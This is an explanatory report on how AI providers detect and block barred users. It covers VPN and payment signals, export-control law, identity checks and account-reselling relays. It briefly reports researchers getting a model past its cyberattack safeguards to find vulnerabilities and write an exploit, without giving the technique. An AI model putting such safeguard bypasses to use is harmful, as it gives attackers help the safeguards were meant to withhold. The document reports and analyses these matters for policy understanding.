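Passing the card check is weak evidence that a flagged user is allowed, because nine in ten barred users pass it. Among flagged accounts without a restricted-region card, 14,400 of 111,910 (13%) still belong to barred users, compared with 14% of flagged accounts before the card check.

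The result also depends on how many barred users there were to begin with, and a provider doesn't know this number. Keeping the two signals exactly as they are and changing only the starting share gives very different precision:

| Barred users as a share of accounts | Precision of the VPN flag | Precision of the flag and card together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 24% |
| 2% | 14% | 77% |
| 10% | 47% | 95% |

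A provider could estimate the starting share of barred accounts by choosing accounts at random and asking their owners for proof of eligibility. If 20 of 1,000 accounts were barred, the true share would probably be between about 1.2% and 3.1%. But some owners would ignore the request, and the provider couldn't tell whether they were barred or just annoyed by it. The check would also inconvenience about 980 customers the provider had no reason to suspect.

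### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one measures what its signal adds to the signals already counted. The example meets this condition because its card percentages apply to accounts that already have a VPN flag. A provider that measures each signal separately across all accounts and then multiplies the ratios can get a badly wrong result.

An engineer in Dublin who works through a company VPN in Frankfurt might set off four alarms: the IP address belongs to a data centre, the Irish card doesn't match the German IP address, the laptop is on Dublin time, and there is a gap between the two delays. The VPN causes all four. If the first alarm has a ratio of 8 and the software assigns each of the others a ratio of 3, it multiplies the odds by 8 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 and puts the chance that the engineer is barred at 82%. But if the last three alarms are just as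 common among entitled VPN users as among barred ones, they add no evidence, and the chance is still 14%.

The same mistake can let through people who should be blocked. Suppose an intermediary sells a barred user an account that comes with a server, a card and a phone number, all from Singapore. The three match because the intermediary arranged them all, but a provider may take them for independent sources and treat the match as strong evidence that the user is allowed.

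Suppose each Singaporean signal is four times as common among entitled customers as among barred users, so each divides the odds that an account belongs to a barred user by 4. If the three signals are independent, together they divide the odds by 64, from 1 to 49 down to 1 to 3,136. If they always occur together, the second and third add no information, and the odds fall only to 1 to 196. In that case, a provider that assumed independence would expect about 320 barred users per million accounts with all three signals, when there were really about 5,100.

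Adding signals helps most when no single person controls all of their sources. An IP address and the network delay measured to it both depend on whoever runs the VPN server the user connects through. A bank that opened an account in person is independent of the VPN company, but its check doesn't help when a barred user rents access to someone else's account, because the bank checked the account's owner, not the user.

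### What happens when users adapt

Once barred users learn which signals get people suspended, they have a reason to change their behaviour. Entitled customers mostly have no such reason, since they don't expect to be suspended. A rule can therefore stop catching barred users while still flagging entitled customers by mistake.

Continuing with invented numbers, suppose three-quarters of the barred users the combined rule would have caught start paying with a card from another country. Later, half of all the barred users the VPN flag used to catch move to VPN exits it doesn't detect.

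| Stage | Barred users caught | Entitled customers caught | Precision | Share of barred users caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1,600 | 490 | 77% | 8% |
| After barred users change cards | 400 | 490 | 45% | 2% |
| After they also change exits | 200 | 490 | 29% | 1% |

A provider that tracks only the number of flags would see a drop of two-thirds, from 2,090 to 690. It could easily conclude that the rule had worked and barred users had left, although all 20,000 are still there. Flags fall both when barred users leave and when they stay but escape detection, so the provider needs other evidence, such as the random audit, to tell which has happened.

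The table leaves out the barred users who would give up instead of adapting. Casual users are the most likely to give up, while a well-funded laboratory can adapt before it opens its first account.

Signals also differ in how quickly they become less useful as users learn to evade them. Changing a time zone setting is easy, while opening a new bank account may require a trip abroad and an interview. A provider might sensibly keep some of its rules secret to slow evasion, but secrecy makes it harder for the 490 wrongly flagged customers to understand what happened and correct it.

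### How suspicious is suspicious enough

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If the only choice is to refuse or accept, refusing does less expected harm when

odds that the user is barred > harm of a false block ÷ harm of a missed user

A provider that thinks a missed user is ten times as harmful as a false block should refuse anyone with odds above 1 to 10. The VPN flag alone gives odds of about 1 to 6, so this provider would accept blocking all 98,000 entitled customers who have the flag. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, it needs better than even odds, and only the combined rule qualifies. If it thinks a false block is five times as harmful as a missed user, neither rule is good enough.

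The calculation treats all missed users as equally harmful, which is a poor assumption for these restrictions. A student in Minsk who gets help with homework probably does no noticeable damage, while a laboratory that copies a model's abilities might do a great deal. If the provider raises the average harm of a missed user to account for the laboratory, it will refuse more VPN users. But the laboratory is probably among the 4,000 barred users whom the VPN flag doesn't catch, so the provider would wrongly block more permitted users and mainly stop students in return.

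The two harms also fall on different people. A wrongly blocked customer loses the service, and the provider loses a subscription. If a missed user causes harm, most of it falls on the public, while the provider has earned a fee. A provider guided only by its commercial interests would probably set the threshold too high and miss too many barred users. Fines for missed users encourage it to set a lower threshold, and no regulator in this field fines a company for wrongly refusing a customer.

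### Refuse, limit, ask or suspend

A provider has more options than accepting or refusing, and they spread the cost of a mistake differently.

| Response to a suspicious score | Cost if the customer is entitled | Effect if the user is barred |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at sign-up | Loses a service they don't yet rely on, and can try a rival | Can try again with other details |
| Limit the account, for example to weaker models | Pays for less than they expected, perhaps without learning why | Keeps part of the service |
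| Ask for more proof | Spends time and gives up some privacy; a few can't or won't comply | Some leave, others find a way to pass |
| Suspend | Loses saved conversations and work in progress | Loses the account, and learns that something gave it away |

Asking for proof works best in the invented example. Suppose the provider asks all 114,000 accounts with a VPN flag for more evidence. If 90% of the 98,000 entitled customers supply it, 88,200 keep access and 9,800 lose it. If 30% of the 16,000 barred users also pass, 4,800 keep access and 11,200 are stopped. The provider therefore stops 56% of all barred users while wrongly blocking 9,800 customers. Refusing every flagged account would stop 80% of barred users but wrongly block all 98,000 entitled customers with the flag.

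The drawback is that 88,200 people who did nothing wrong have to prove it. The most common way is a passport check, which is much more burdensome than entering a password. The pass rate also wouldn't stay at 30%, since barred users can adapt to this check as they did to the others.

Usage limits suit doubtful cases in which the harm depends on how much someone uses the model. A cap of a few dozen questions a day barely affects most people who chat with a model, and it makes large-scale copying of the model's answers much slower. It doesn't stop an operator with thousands of accounts or block a single dangerous question.

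Suspension is hardest on business customers. If the Nairobi company with the homework app loses its API account because of a suspicious login, every pupil loses access to the app that same afternoon. Those pupils have no relationship with the provider and can't appeal. A warning period would protect them, but it would also give a barred company time to finish what it was doing. A few days' notice seems a small risk for an account with two years of steady use, but a larger one for an account that opened yesterday and is already sending requests at its limit.

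Appeals correct some mistakes and give the provider information about its error rate, but that information is skewed. People appeal only if they know that they can appeal, can write in a language the provider's staff read, and think it worth the trouble. A wrongly blocked customer who pays $20 a month may subscribe to a rival instead, and the provider will count the case as a correct block.

### The 90% estimate in the Yahoo case

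Courts and regulators have seldom said how accurate a location check must be. The best-known attempt to set a figure was in *LICRA v. Yahoo*, a case heard in Paris in 2000. LICRA, a French organisation that campaigns against racism and antisemitism, and a union of Jewish students sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. French criminal law forbids displaying such items. That May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make the auctions impossible to reach from France.

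Yahoo replied that it had no technical way to do this. To check, the judge appointed the British programmer Ben Laurie, the French engineer François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. They estimated that about 70% of the IP addresses of users in France could be matched to a French internet provider. The main exceptions were large networks such as AOL, whose French subscribers appeared to be in Virginia.

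The experts thought that Yahoo could bring the rate close to 90% by also asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. To raise the total from 70% to 90%, the question had to stop two-thirds of the remaining users, all of whom could get in by lying. Cerf pointed out this weakness himself. Soon after the ruling, Laurie publicly apologised for his part and called the measures trivially easy to avoid.

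On 20 November 2000, Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day after that. He noted that Yahoo already showed advertisements in French to visitors from France, so it could evidently identify many of them. Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide in January 2001, so the 90% estimate was never properly tested.

The judge was therefore willing to require a check that the experts estimated would miss at least one user in ten. False blocks mattered little, because a Belgian mistaken for a French visitor would lose only the chance to bid on a medal. In 2000 most of the 30% came from networks that accidentally hid their subscribers' country. Databases now put fewer than 1% of ordinary users in the wrong country, and most of the people a check misses are likely to be hiding on purpose.

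### Fines for data that companies already had

In American sanctions cases, a check's success rate matters less than whether the company used the information it had. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces the sanctions, and a company can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know that a customer was in an embargoed place. Several cryptocurrency companies have settled cases in which their records contained the customers' IP addresses.

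| Company and date of settlement | Transactions at issue | Total value | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, December 2020 | 183 | $9,127.79 | $98,830 |
| BitPay, February 2021 | 2,102 | about $129,000 | $507,375 |
| Kraken, November 2022 | 826 | about $1.68 million | $362,158.70 |
| ShapeShift, September 2025 | 17,183 | about $12.6 million | $750,000 |

BitGo, a digital wallet provider, recorded IP addresses at login to protect accounts from intruders. It didn't check them against the list of embargoed places, and people in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria used its wallets. Their transactions averaged about $50, and BitGo paid almost eleven times their total value in a sanctions settlement.

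BitPay handles cryptocurrency payments for shops. It screened the shops, which were its own customers, but not their buyers, even though it received the buyers' names and addresses and, from late 2017, their IP addresses. An AI provider has a similar relationship with the users of an app built on its API, except that it usually receives no data about them. BitPay's case suggests that if a provider started to require its business customers to share each user's country or IP address, OFAC would expect the provider to use that data.

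Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, checked IP addresses only when a customer opened an account, so someone who had signed up elsewhere could trade from Iran. A provider that verifies a card or phone number once and then charges the card every month leaves much the same gap. Kraken reported the violations itself, which helps explain why it paid about a fifth of the transactions' value. It also agreed to spend $100,000 on sanctions controls.

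In December 2025, the wallet company Exodus settled for $3,103,360 after its support staff had helped customers in Iran and advised some of them to use a VPN. A company that gives such advice can hardly argue that it couldn't have known where the customer was.

None of these five cases depended on a VPN that slipped past a careful check. OFAC's 2021 guidance for cryptocurrency companies recommends looking for VPNs by comparing addresses with known VPN exits and noticing improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. It sets no limit on how many VPN users a company may miss. Settlements are also weak precedents, because the companies agreed to pay without a court deciding what the law required.

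For AI providers, OFAC's approach matters most for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the occupied parts of Ukraine, which are under broad embargoes. The United States has no comparable embargo on China. Providers usually turn away people in China under their own terms, and a provider that fails to block one usually breaks no sanctions law.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Export controls could eventually fill part of that gap, but American law has treated remote use much more lightly than shipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided in 2009 that they didn't cover renting out computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has also taken the view that a company exports nothing when it lets people abroad use software on an American server,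 as long as they can't download it and receive no code or controlled technology. A model API fits that description closely, because the customer sends text and gets text back while the model stays on the provider's servers.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill with two versions, would give BIS clear authority over some remote use. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of chips. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, gives the example of a Chinese firm that can't buy advanced chips without a licence but can rent a cluster of them in an overseas data centre and use them over the internet. Under the bill, BIS could require a licence for the rental too.

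The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) sets several conditions that all have to hold:

- The item is on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of goods, software and technology under export control.
- The user is a "foreign person of concern", which includes companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- The user reaches the item from outside the United States through a "cloud infrastructure service".
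- The Secretary of Commerce determines that its use has demonstrated a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, for instance by training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build.

The bill takes its definition of a cloud infrastructure service from a government standard for "Infrastructure as a Service", in which a customer rents processors and storage and runs software it chooses. An ordinary API customer instead sends questions to a finished product, which the same standard calls "Software as a Service". The Senate version would therefore cover a laboratory that rents chips to train its own model, but not one that sends questions to Claude or ChatGPT.

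*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the Senate definition is too narrow even for chips. A company could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the cloud company runs the machines and the customer never rents them directly. IAPS recommends extending the definition to such platforms. It also notes that the version the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 has a much broader definition, which appears to cover software services and so could give BIS clear authority over access to AI models.

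Even with that authority, BIS would still have to write a rule for models. The previous administration had put the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the control list. BIS formally deleted that entry in a November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The order that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026 shows how unclear current law is. According to IAPS, the Commerce Department's letter relied on controls against military-intelligence users and required a licence to export or transfer the models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the United States. It is uncertain whether that includes answering a question from abroad, because the weights don't move. Anthropic cut off access to the models, so it apparently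 assumed that the order covered remote use.

As of 5 December 2026, neither version of the Act is law. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee in December 2025. On 3 December 2026 the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers want to put in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the package includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, which could be the Act's main provision or something weaker. In July, the Senate's defence bill contained only a related requirement that the Commerce Department, before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, certify that the exports wouldn't facilitate remote access by unauthorised parties (WBIW, *Sen.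 Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

BIS acted before Congress, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. A seller now needs a licence to deliver chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies at that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

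In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. No regulation specifies whether 77% is a high probability. BIS has been similarly vague about what counts as adequate checking. A rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires buyers to use "rigorous" procedures to identify their customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, but it doesn't specify an error rate.

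Both the bill and the November rule depend on where a company or its parent is headquartered, so both would cover a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary even if every location signal correctly pointed to Singapore.

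## When the rule concerns nationality, residence or ownership

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two frontier models by nationality. An IP address, a payment card or a phone's location can't establish a user's nationality, and Anthropic had no other way to check it, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

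Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required it to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

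The dispute behind the order was about safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a much more serious account, summarised in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were a last resort.

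On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence even for foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't mention any new way to check nationality in its account of the settlement.

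### What perfect geolocation would have got wrong

Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Serving only devices in the United States would have broken the order, because well over ten million people there are foreign nationals under the export rules. The rules roughly define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with exceptions for refugees and people granted asylum. Restricting access by location would also have cut off the several million Americans who live abroad.

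| Customer | Result of a perfect location check | Status under the order |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago | United States | Allowed |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | United States | Barred |
| French citizen with a green card in Boston | United States | Allowed |
| US citizen in Lisbon | Portugal | Unclear |
| Portuguese citizen in Lisbon | Portugal | Barred |

It is unclear whether the order covers the American in Lisbon. Anthropic described it as covering foreign nationals, but the letter also restricted "sending or taking" the models out of the country.

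Checking passports would have been more accurate, but not fully reliable. The green-card holder in Boston has a French passport, so Anthropic would have had to ask for a second document. About half of Americans have no valid passport, and most US driver's licences don't state citizenship. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and the order took effect immediately.

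Anthropic would also have depended on business customers to check their own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, including through internal tools that send requests automatically (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). A bank's coding tool, for example, might send Fable 5 questions from staff in six countries through one account key. The partial approval of 26 June avoided much of this difficulty, because a known organisation can check its employees' status in a way that isn't possible through an open sign-up page.

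Even with a perfect nationality check, foreigners could still have received the model's answers. The R Street Institute points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the reply.

### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department issued the order in an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that the letter's military-intelligence rule applies only to users from certain countries, such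 as Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality, including, on its face, civilians in countries such as Norway.

The letter relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national there is legally treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The legal question is therefore what counts as releasing a model.

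Rozenshtein considers three things the rules might cover. The model's weights are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff and not its ordinary users. Some of the model's answers might also be covered, since the rules apply to information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. The broadest reading covers any use of the running model, but Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that the law extends to this. He still calls the government's overall authority "plausible".

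The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical. A Fable user sees only the model's replies, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The department could answer that access amounts to a release because a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. This is a fair reply, but Anthropic's accounts of large distillation campaigns make copying a model through its answers look more practical than the comparison with object code suggests.

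A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not a release. The government lifted the order a week later.

Most of the criticism concerned the government's choice of tool. Just Security objected that a private letter left the industry and the public to guess what the threat was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britons from a chatbot. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

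The export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock cyberattack abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical facts later. That is a reasonable argument for a pause, but a weaker one for dividing users by nationality, because an American criminal could have unlocked the same abilities with the same technique.

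### Anthropic's ownership rule

Nationality is easier to check than company ownership, because many people have a document that states it, such as a passport. To find out who owns a company, a provider may have to search registers in several countries, some of them closed to the public.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among those likely to lose access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" (Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025)). Since Anthropic expected to lose that much,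 it presumably means to enforce the rule, at least against its large customers.

The word "indirectly" can be hard to apply. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a software firm in Dublin. The firm's Irish founders own the other 30%.

| Method | Calculation | Result for the Dublin firm |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stakes | 60% × 70% = 42% | Allowed |
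| Follow control down the chain | 60% is a majority in Singapore, and 70% is a majority in Dublin | Barred |

The first method measures how much of the Dublin firm's profit belongs to the Beijing company. The second identifies who can give the firm orders. The Beijing company can outvote the other shareholders in the Singapore company, which can outvote the Dublin firm's founders, so the Beijing company can decide what the Dublin firm does. US sanctions law uses the second method, though a stake of exactly half is enough. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method, but it also bars companies whose ownership structures subject them to control from a restricted region, which suggests the second.

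Now suppose the Singapore company owns only 40% of the Dublin firm, a Shenzhen fund owns 15%, and the founders own 45%. No single owner has a majority, but owners connected with China together own 55%. A provider that looks only for a majority shareholder would accept this firm, but one that adds the stakes together would refuse it.

To apply the rule properly, a provider would need shareholder lists for the customer and each company above it, evidence of where each has its headquarters, and any agreements that give a minority shareholder control of the board. Ireland and Singapore make lists of a company's direct shareholders available to the public. If the middle company were in the British Virgin Islands instead, the provider would probably have to ask the customer for the list and trust the answer. Owners can also sell their shares, so a check from last year may be out of date.

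Even a complete shareholder list can fail to show that a company is Chinese. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so a check for majority Chinese ownership might not identify it. Its headquarters in Hangzhou shows that it is a Chinese company.

Reports differ on whether the rule on individual owners concerns origin or residence. Meduza describes the current policy as covering companies controlled by people "from" unsupported regions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) refers to people "there". If a Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto for ten years owns a design studio in the city, the policy would cover the studio under Meduza's wording but not under EconoTimes'.

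Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks an organisation for its legal name, address and business registration number, and for photo ID from the person who applies. It doesn't mention shareholder records. With a registration number, Anthropic can look up the Dublin firm and find the Singapore company, but it would have to do the rest of the research itself or ask for more information.

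### Ant and ByteDance

OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* and Chang's (2026) *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* both relay a July 2026 Financial Times report that staff at two of China's largest technology companies were using Claude. Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had reportedly given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly let engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses rather than arranging access itself, and the engineers connected through VPNs. Five ByteDance employees described the practice.

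OODA Loop's summary includes no reply from Ant or ByteDance. Anthropic responded by increasing its efforts to detect access through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs, according to Chang.

To Anthropic, Ant's traffic would appear to come from a Singapore company on a Singapore network. Anthropic would have to know that the company belongs to Ant, which isn't hard to discover for such a well-known group but would be for an obscure one. The ByteDance engineers would look like unrelated individuals with personal subscriptions. Their employer's name would be in ByteDance's expense records, but Anthropic can't see those, and ownership research wouldn't help, so it would have to rely on detecting the VPNs.

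Enforcement is harder still when sales go through cloud platforms, because Anthropic depends on the platform's checks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) also reported that the ban on Russian-controlled organisations extends to cloud platforms. But applying the rules to these customers doesn't help Anthropic identify them. If a cloud company checks only that a buyer has a valid contract and a working payment method, a subsidiary in Singapore will pass.

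### What Anthropic asks people to prove

Anthropic began asking some customers for identity documents in April 2026. A customer photographs a passport, driver's licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents. An outside company, Persona, collects the images. A revised privacy policy that took effect on 8 July also mentions a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can use to compare the selfie with the document photo.

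Anthropic describes the triggers for an identity check only vaguely, citing "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks and other safety and compliance measures. EconoTimes adds that access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can also lead to a check. In June, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the new privacy policy's ID requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)).

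Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might want identity checks so it could bring back Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This now looks unlikely, because both models returned a week before the policy took effect, the policy excluded business subscriptions, and Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which usually don't establish nationality.

| Evidence | Nationality | Residence | Employer and its owners |
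|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Shows one nationality; the holder may have others | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| US driver's licence | Usually nothing | An address, possibly an old one | Nothing |
| Residence permit | Usually shown | A right to live in the country, though the holder may be elsewhere | Sometimes names the employer |
| Company registration number | Nothing | Nothing | Leads to the company's entry in a register |

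None of these documents shows where the customer is today. A passport is especially poor evidence of residence, because it can be valid for ten years and its holder can move several times without replacing it. Anthropic's regional rule depends on current location, employer and company ownership, none of which a passport directly establishes.

An identity check can still help enforce the rule. It connects an account to a real person, which makes it harder for one operator to open many accounts, unless the operator borrows or buys other people's identities. It may also deter barred users who don't want to give their names to an American company. A passport from a restricted country also makes it more likely that the customer is in that country, so the provider can use it as one clue among several.

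### Russian and Chinese passports

In October 2026, Russian citizens in Georgia, Armenia and New Zealand reported losing their accounts. The subscriber in New Zealand had a four-year visa, and Anthropic had charged him for another month two days before it suspended his account. Another user could only export old conversations, and his appeal failed. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that the bans affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. Many Russians in Georgia are in that position, since they can stay for a year without a visa and so may have no Georgian document to show.

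A user in Georgia published a message in which Anthropic's security team said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. Tech Times UK notes that nobody has independently confirmed the message is real. If it is, the passport may have been one of several signals. Another possible explanation is "Account creation from an unsupported location", which an earlier version of Anthropic's help page lists among the reasons for a ban after verification. This could apply to someone who signed up in Moscow and later moved to Tbilisi. However, a ban immediately after an upload suggests that the document at least triggered the decision.

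Chinese customers reported less consistent results. According to EconoTimes, one user passed a review with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others continued to use Claude after similar checks. These cases suggest that there is no blanket ban on Chinese passports, though they don't rule out a stricter approach to Russian ones.

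Anthropic's updated usage policy also took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says most of the changes clarify existing rules. Users, including people who had paid for a year or more, reported new identity prompts on 11 November. Stricter enforcement of an old rule could explain the timing, but Anthropic hasn't published the number of checks or closures. People who pass a check have much less reason to post about it than people who lose an account, so these reports don't show how often the checks go wrong.

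Suppose a provider relies on passports alone, and 1,000 flagged customers upload Russian ones. Of these, 700 are in Russia behind VPNs, and 300 live and work abroad for foreign companies. Banning them all would wrongly block those 300 people. The provider could instead ask for a recent payslip, which would show the employer and usually the country, the two facts Anthropic's rule depends on. But payslips are easier to forge than passports, and customers would have to reveal their salaries to keep their access.

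### Privacy and exclusion

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that critics of the checks worry first about biometric data. People can't change the geometry of their face after a leak, as they could a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside support company might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. According to SC Media, users have also objected to Persona's data-retention policies and to the investor Peter Thiel's stakes in both Persona and Anthropic.

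Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the images on its own systems, train models on them, or share them for marketing. It can view the records through Persona, for example when it reviews an appeal. These commitments limit commercial use of the data, but a Russian dissident in Yerevan, whose name, face and account now appear together in one record, is still at risk because Anthropic makes an exception for valid legal demands. The help page also doesn't give the number of days Persona keeps the images.

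The checks exclude some people. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have only an expired passport that their embassy won't renew or a temporary paper document, and Anthropic accepts neither. Anthropic offers several attempts and a help form, which should be enough for someone whose photo was blurry but not for someone who has no accepted document.

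Anthropic's best defence is Aciman's argument that a check gives flagged customers a way to keep their accounts. Five minutes with a camera is better than the suspension they would otherwise face. But the defence works only if customers who comply and are entitled to access keep it, and the reports from New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia suggest that some may not.

### OpenAI and Google

The Information reported in April 2026 that OpenAI bars customers in many of the same countries as Anthropic but had no comparable identity requirement when Anthropic introduced its checks. That month, a Beijing founder lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and switched to OpenAI's equivalent over a weekend. He didn't know whether the new checks were the reason he lost access, but customers who can switch that easily have little reason to submit a passport for an identity check.

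OpenAI checks the identity of some API customers. In April 2025 it introduced organisation verification, which customers had to complete to use certain advanced models. They needed a government ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The country requirement depends on who issued the ID, not where the customer is. A Russian in New Zealand with only a Russian passport would therefore fail it, though they could find the reason in the published rule.

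On 20 November 2026 OpenAI also began to review outside platforms that give their users direct access to its models. EconoTimes reports that these platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This makes the platforms responsible for knowing their users, much as Anthropic relies on cloud companies to know theirs.

Google doesn't appear to ask Gemini users for documents to enforce its country list. It already has a way to collect them, because it accepts government ID when it checks some users' ages, but a passport doesn't show the holder's current country.

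## Relays and resold accounts

A passport check shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A relay, which Chinese developers call a "transfer station", is a server that pools accounts with AI providers and resells access to them, so many users appear to the provider as a few customers.

Suppose a programmer in Hangzhou uses a Chinese payment app to buy credit from a relay. Her coding software sends each question to the relay's server in Los Angeles, which forwards it to the model's provider under one of the relay's accounts and sends back the answer. The provider deals only with the relay, so it checks the relay's server and account details instead of hers.

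| Check | What the provider finds | Whom or what it describes |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | A data centre in Los Angeles | The relay's server |
| Network delay | A time that fits Los Angeles | The trip between the provider and the relay |
| Payment card | A working card from a supported country | Whoever paid for the account |
| Identity document | A valid passport and a matching selfie | Whoever opened the account |
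| Device data | Nothing, or whatever the relay sends | The relay |

All of these results can be accurate. The server really is in Los Angeles, and the person who opened the account may live in Ohio. A better IP database or a stricter passport check would return the same results.

Some sellers offer the account itself instead. The buyer logs in directly, so the provider still receives the buyer's time zone, browser language and IP address (or their VPN's), all of which a relay would hide.

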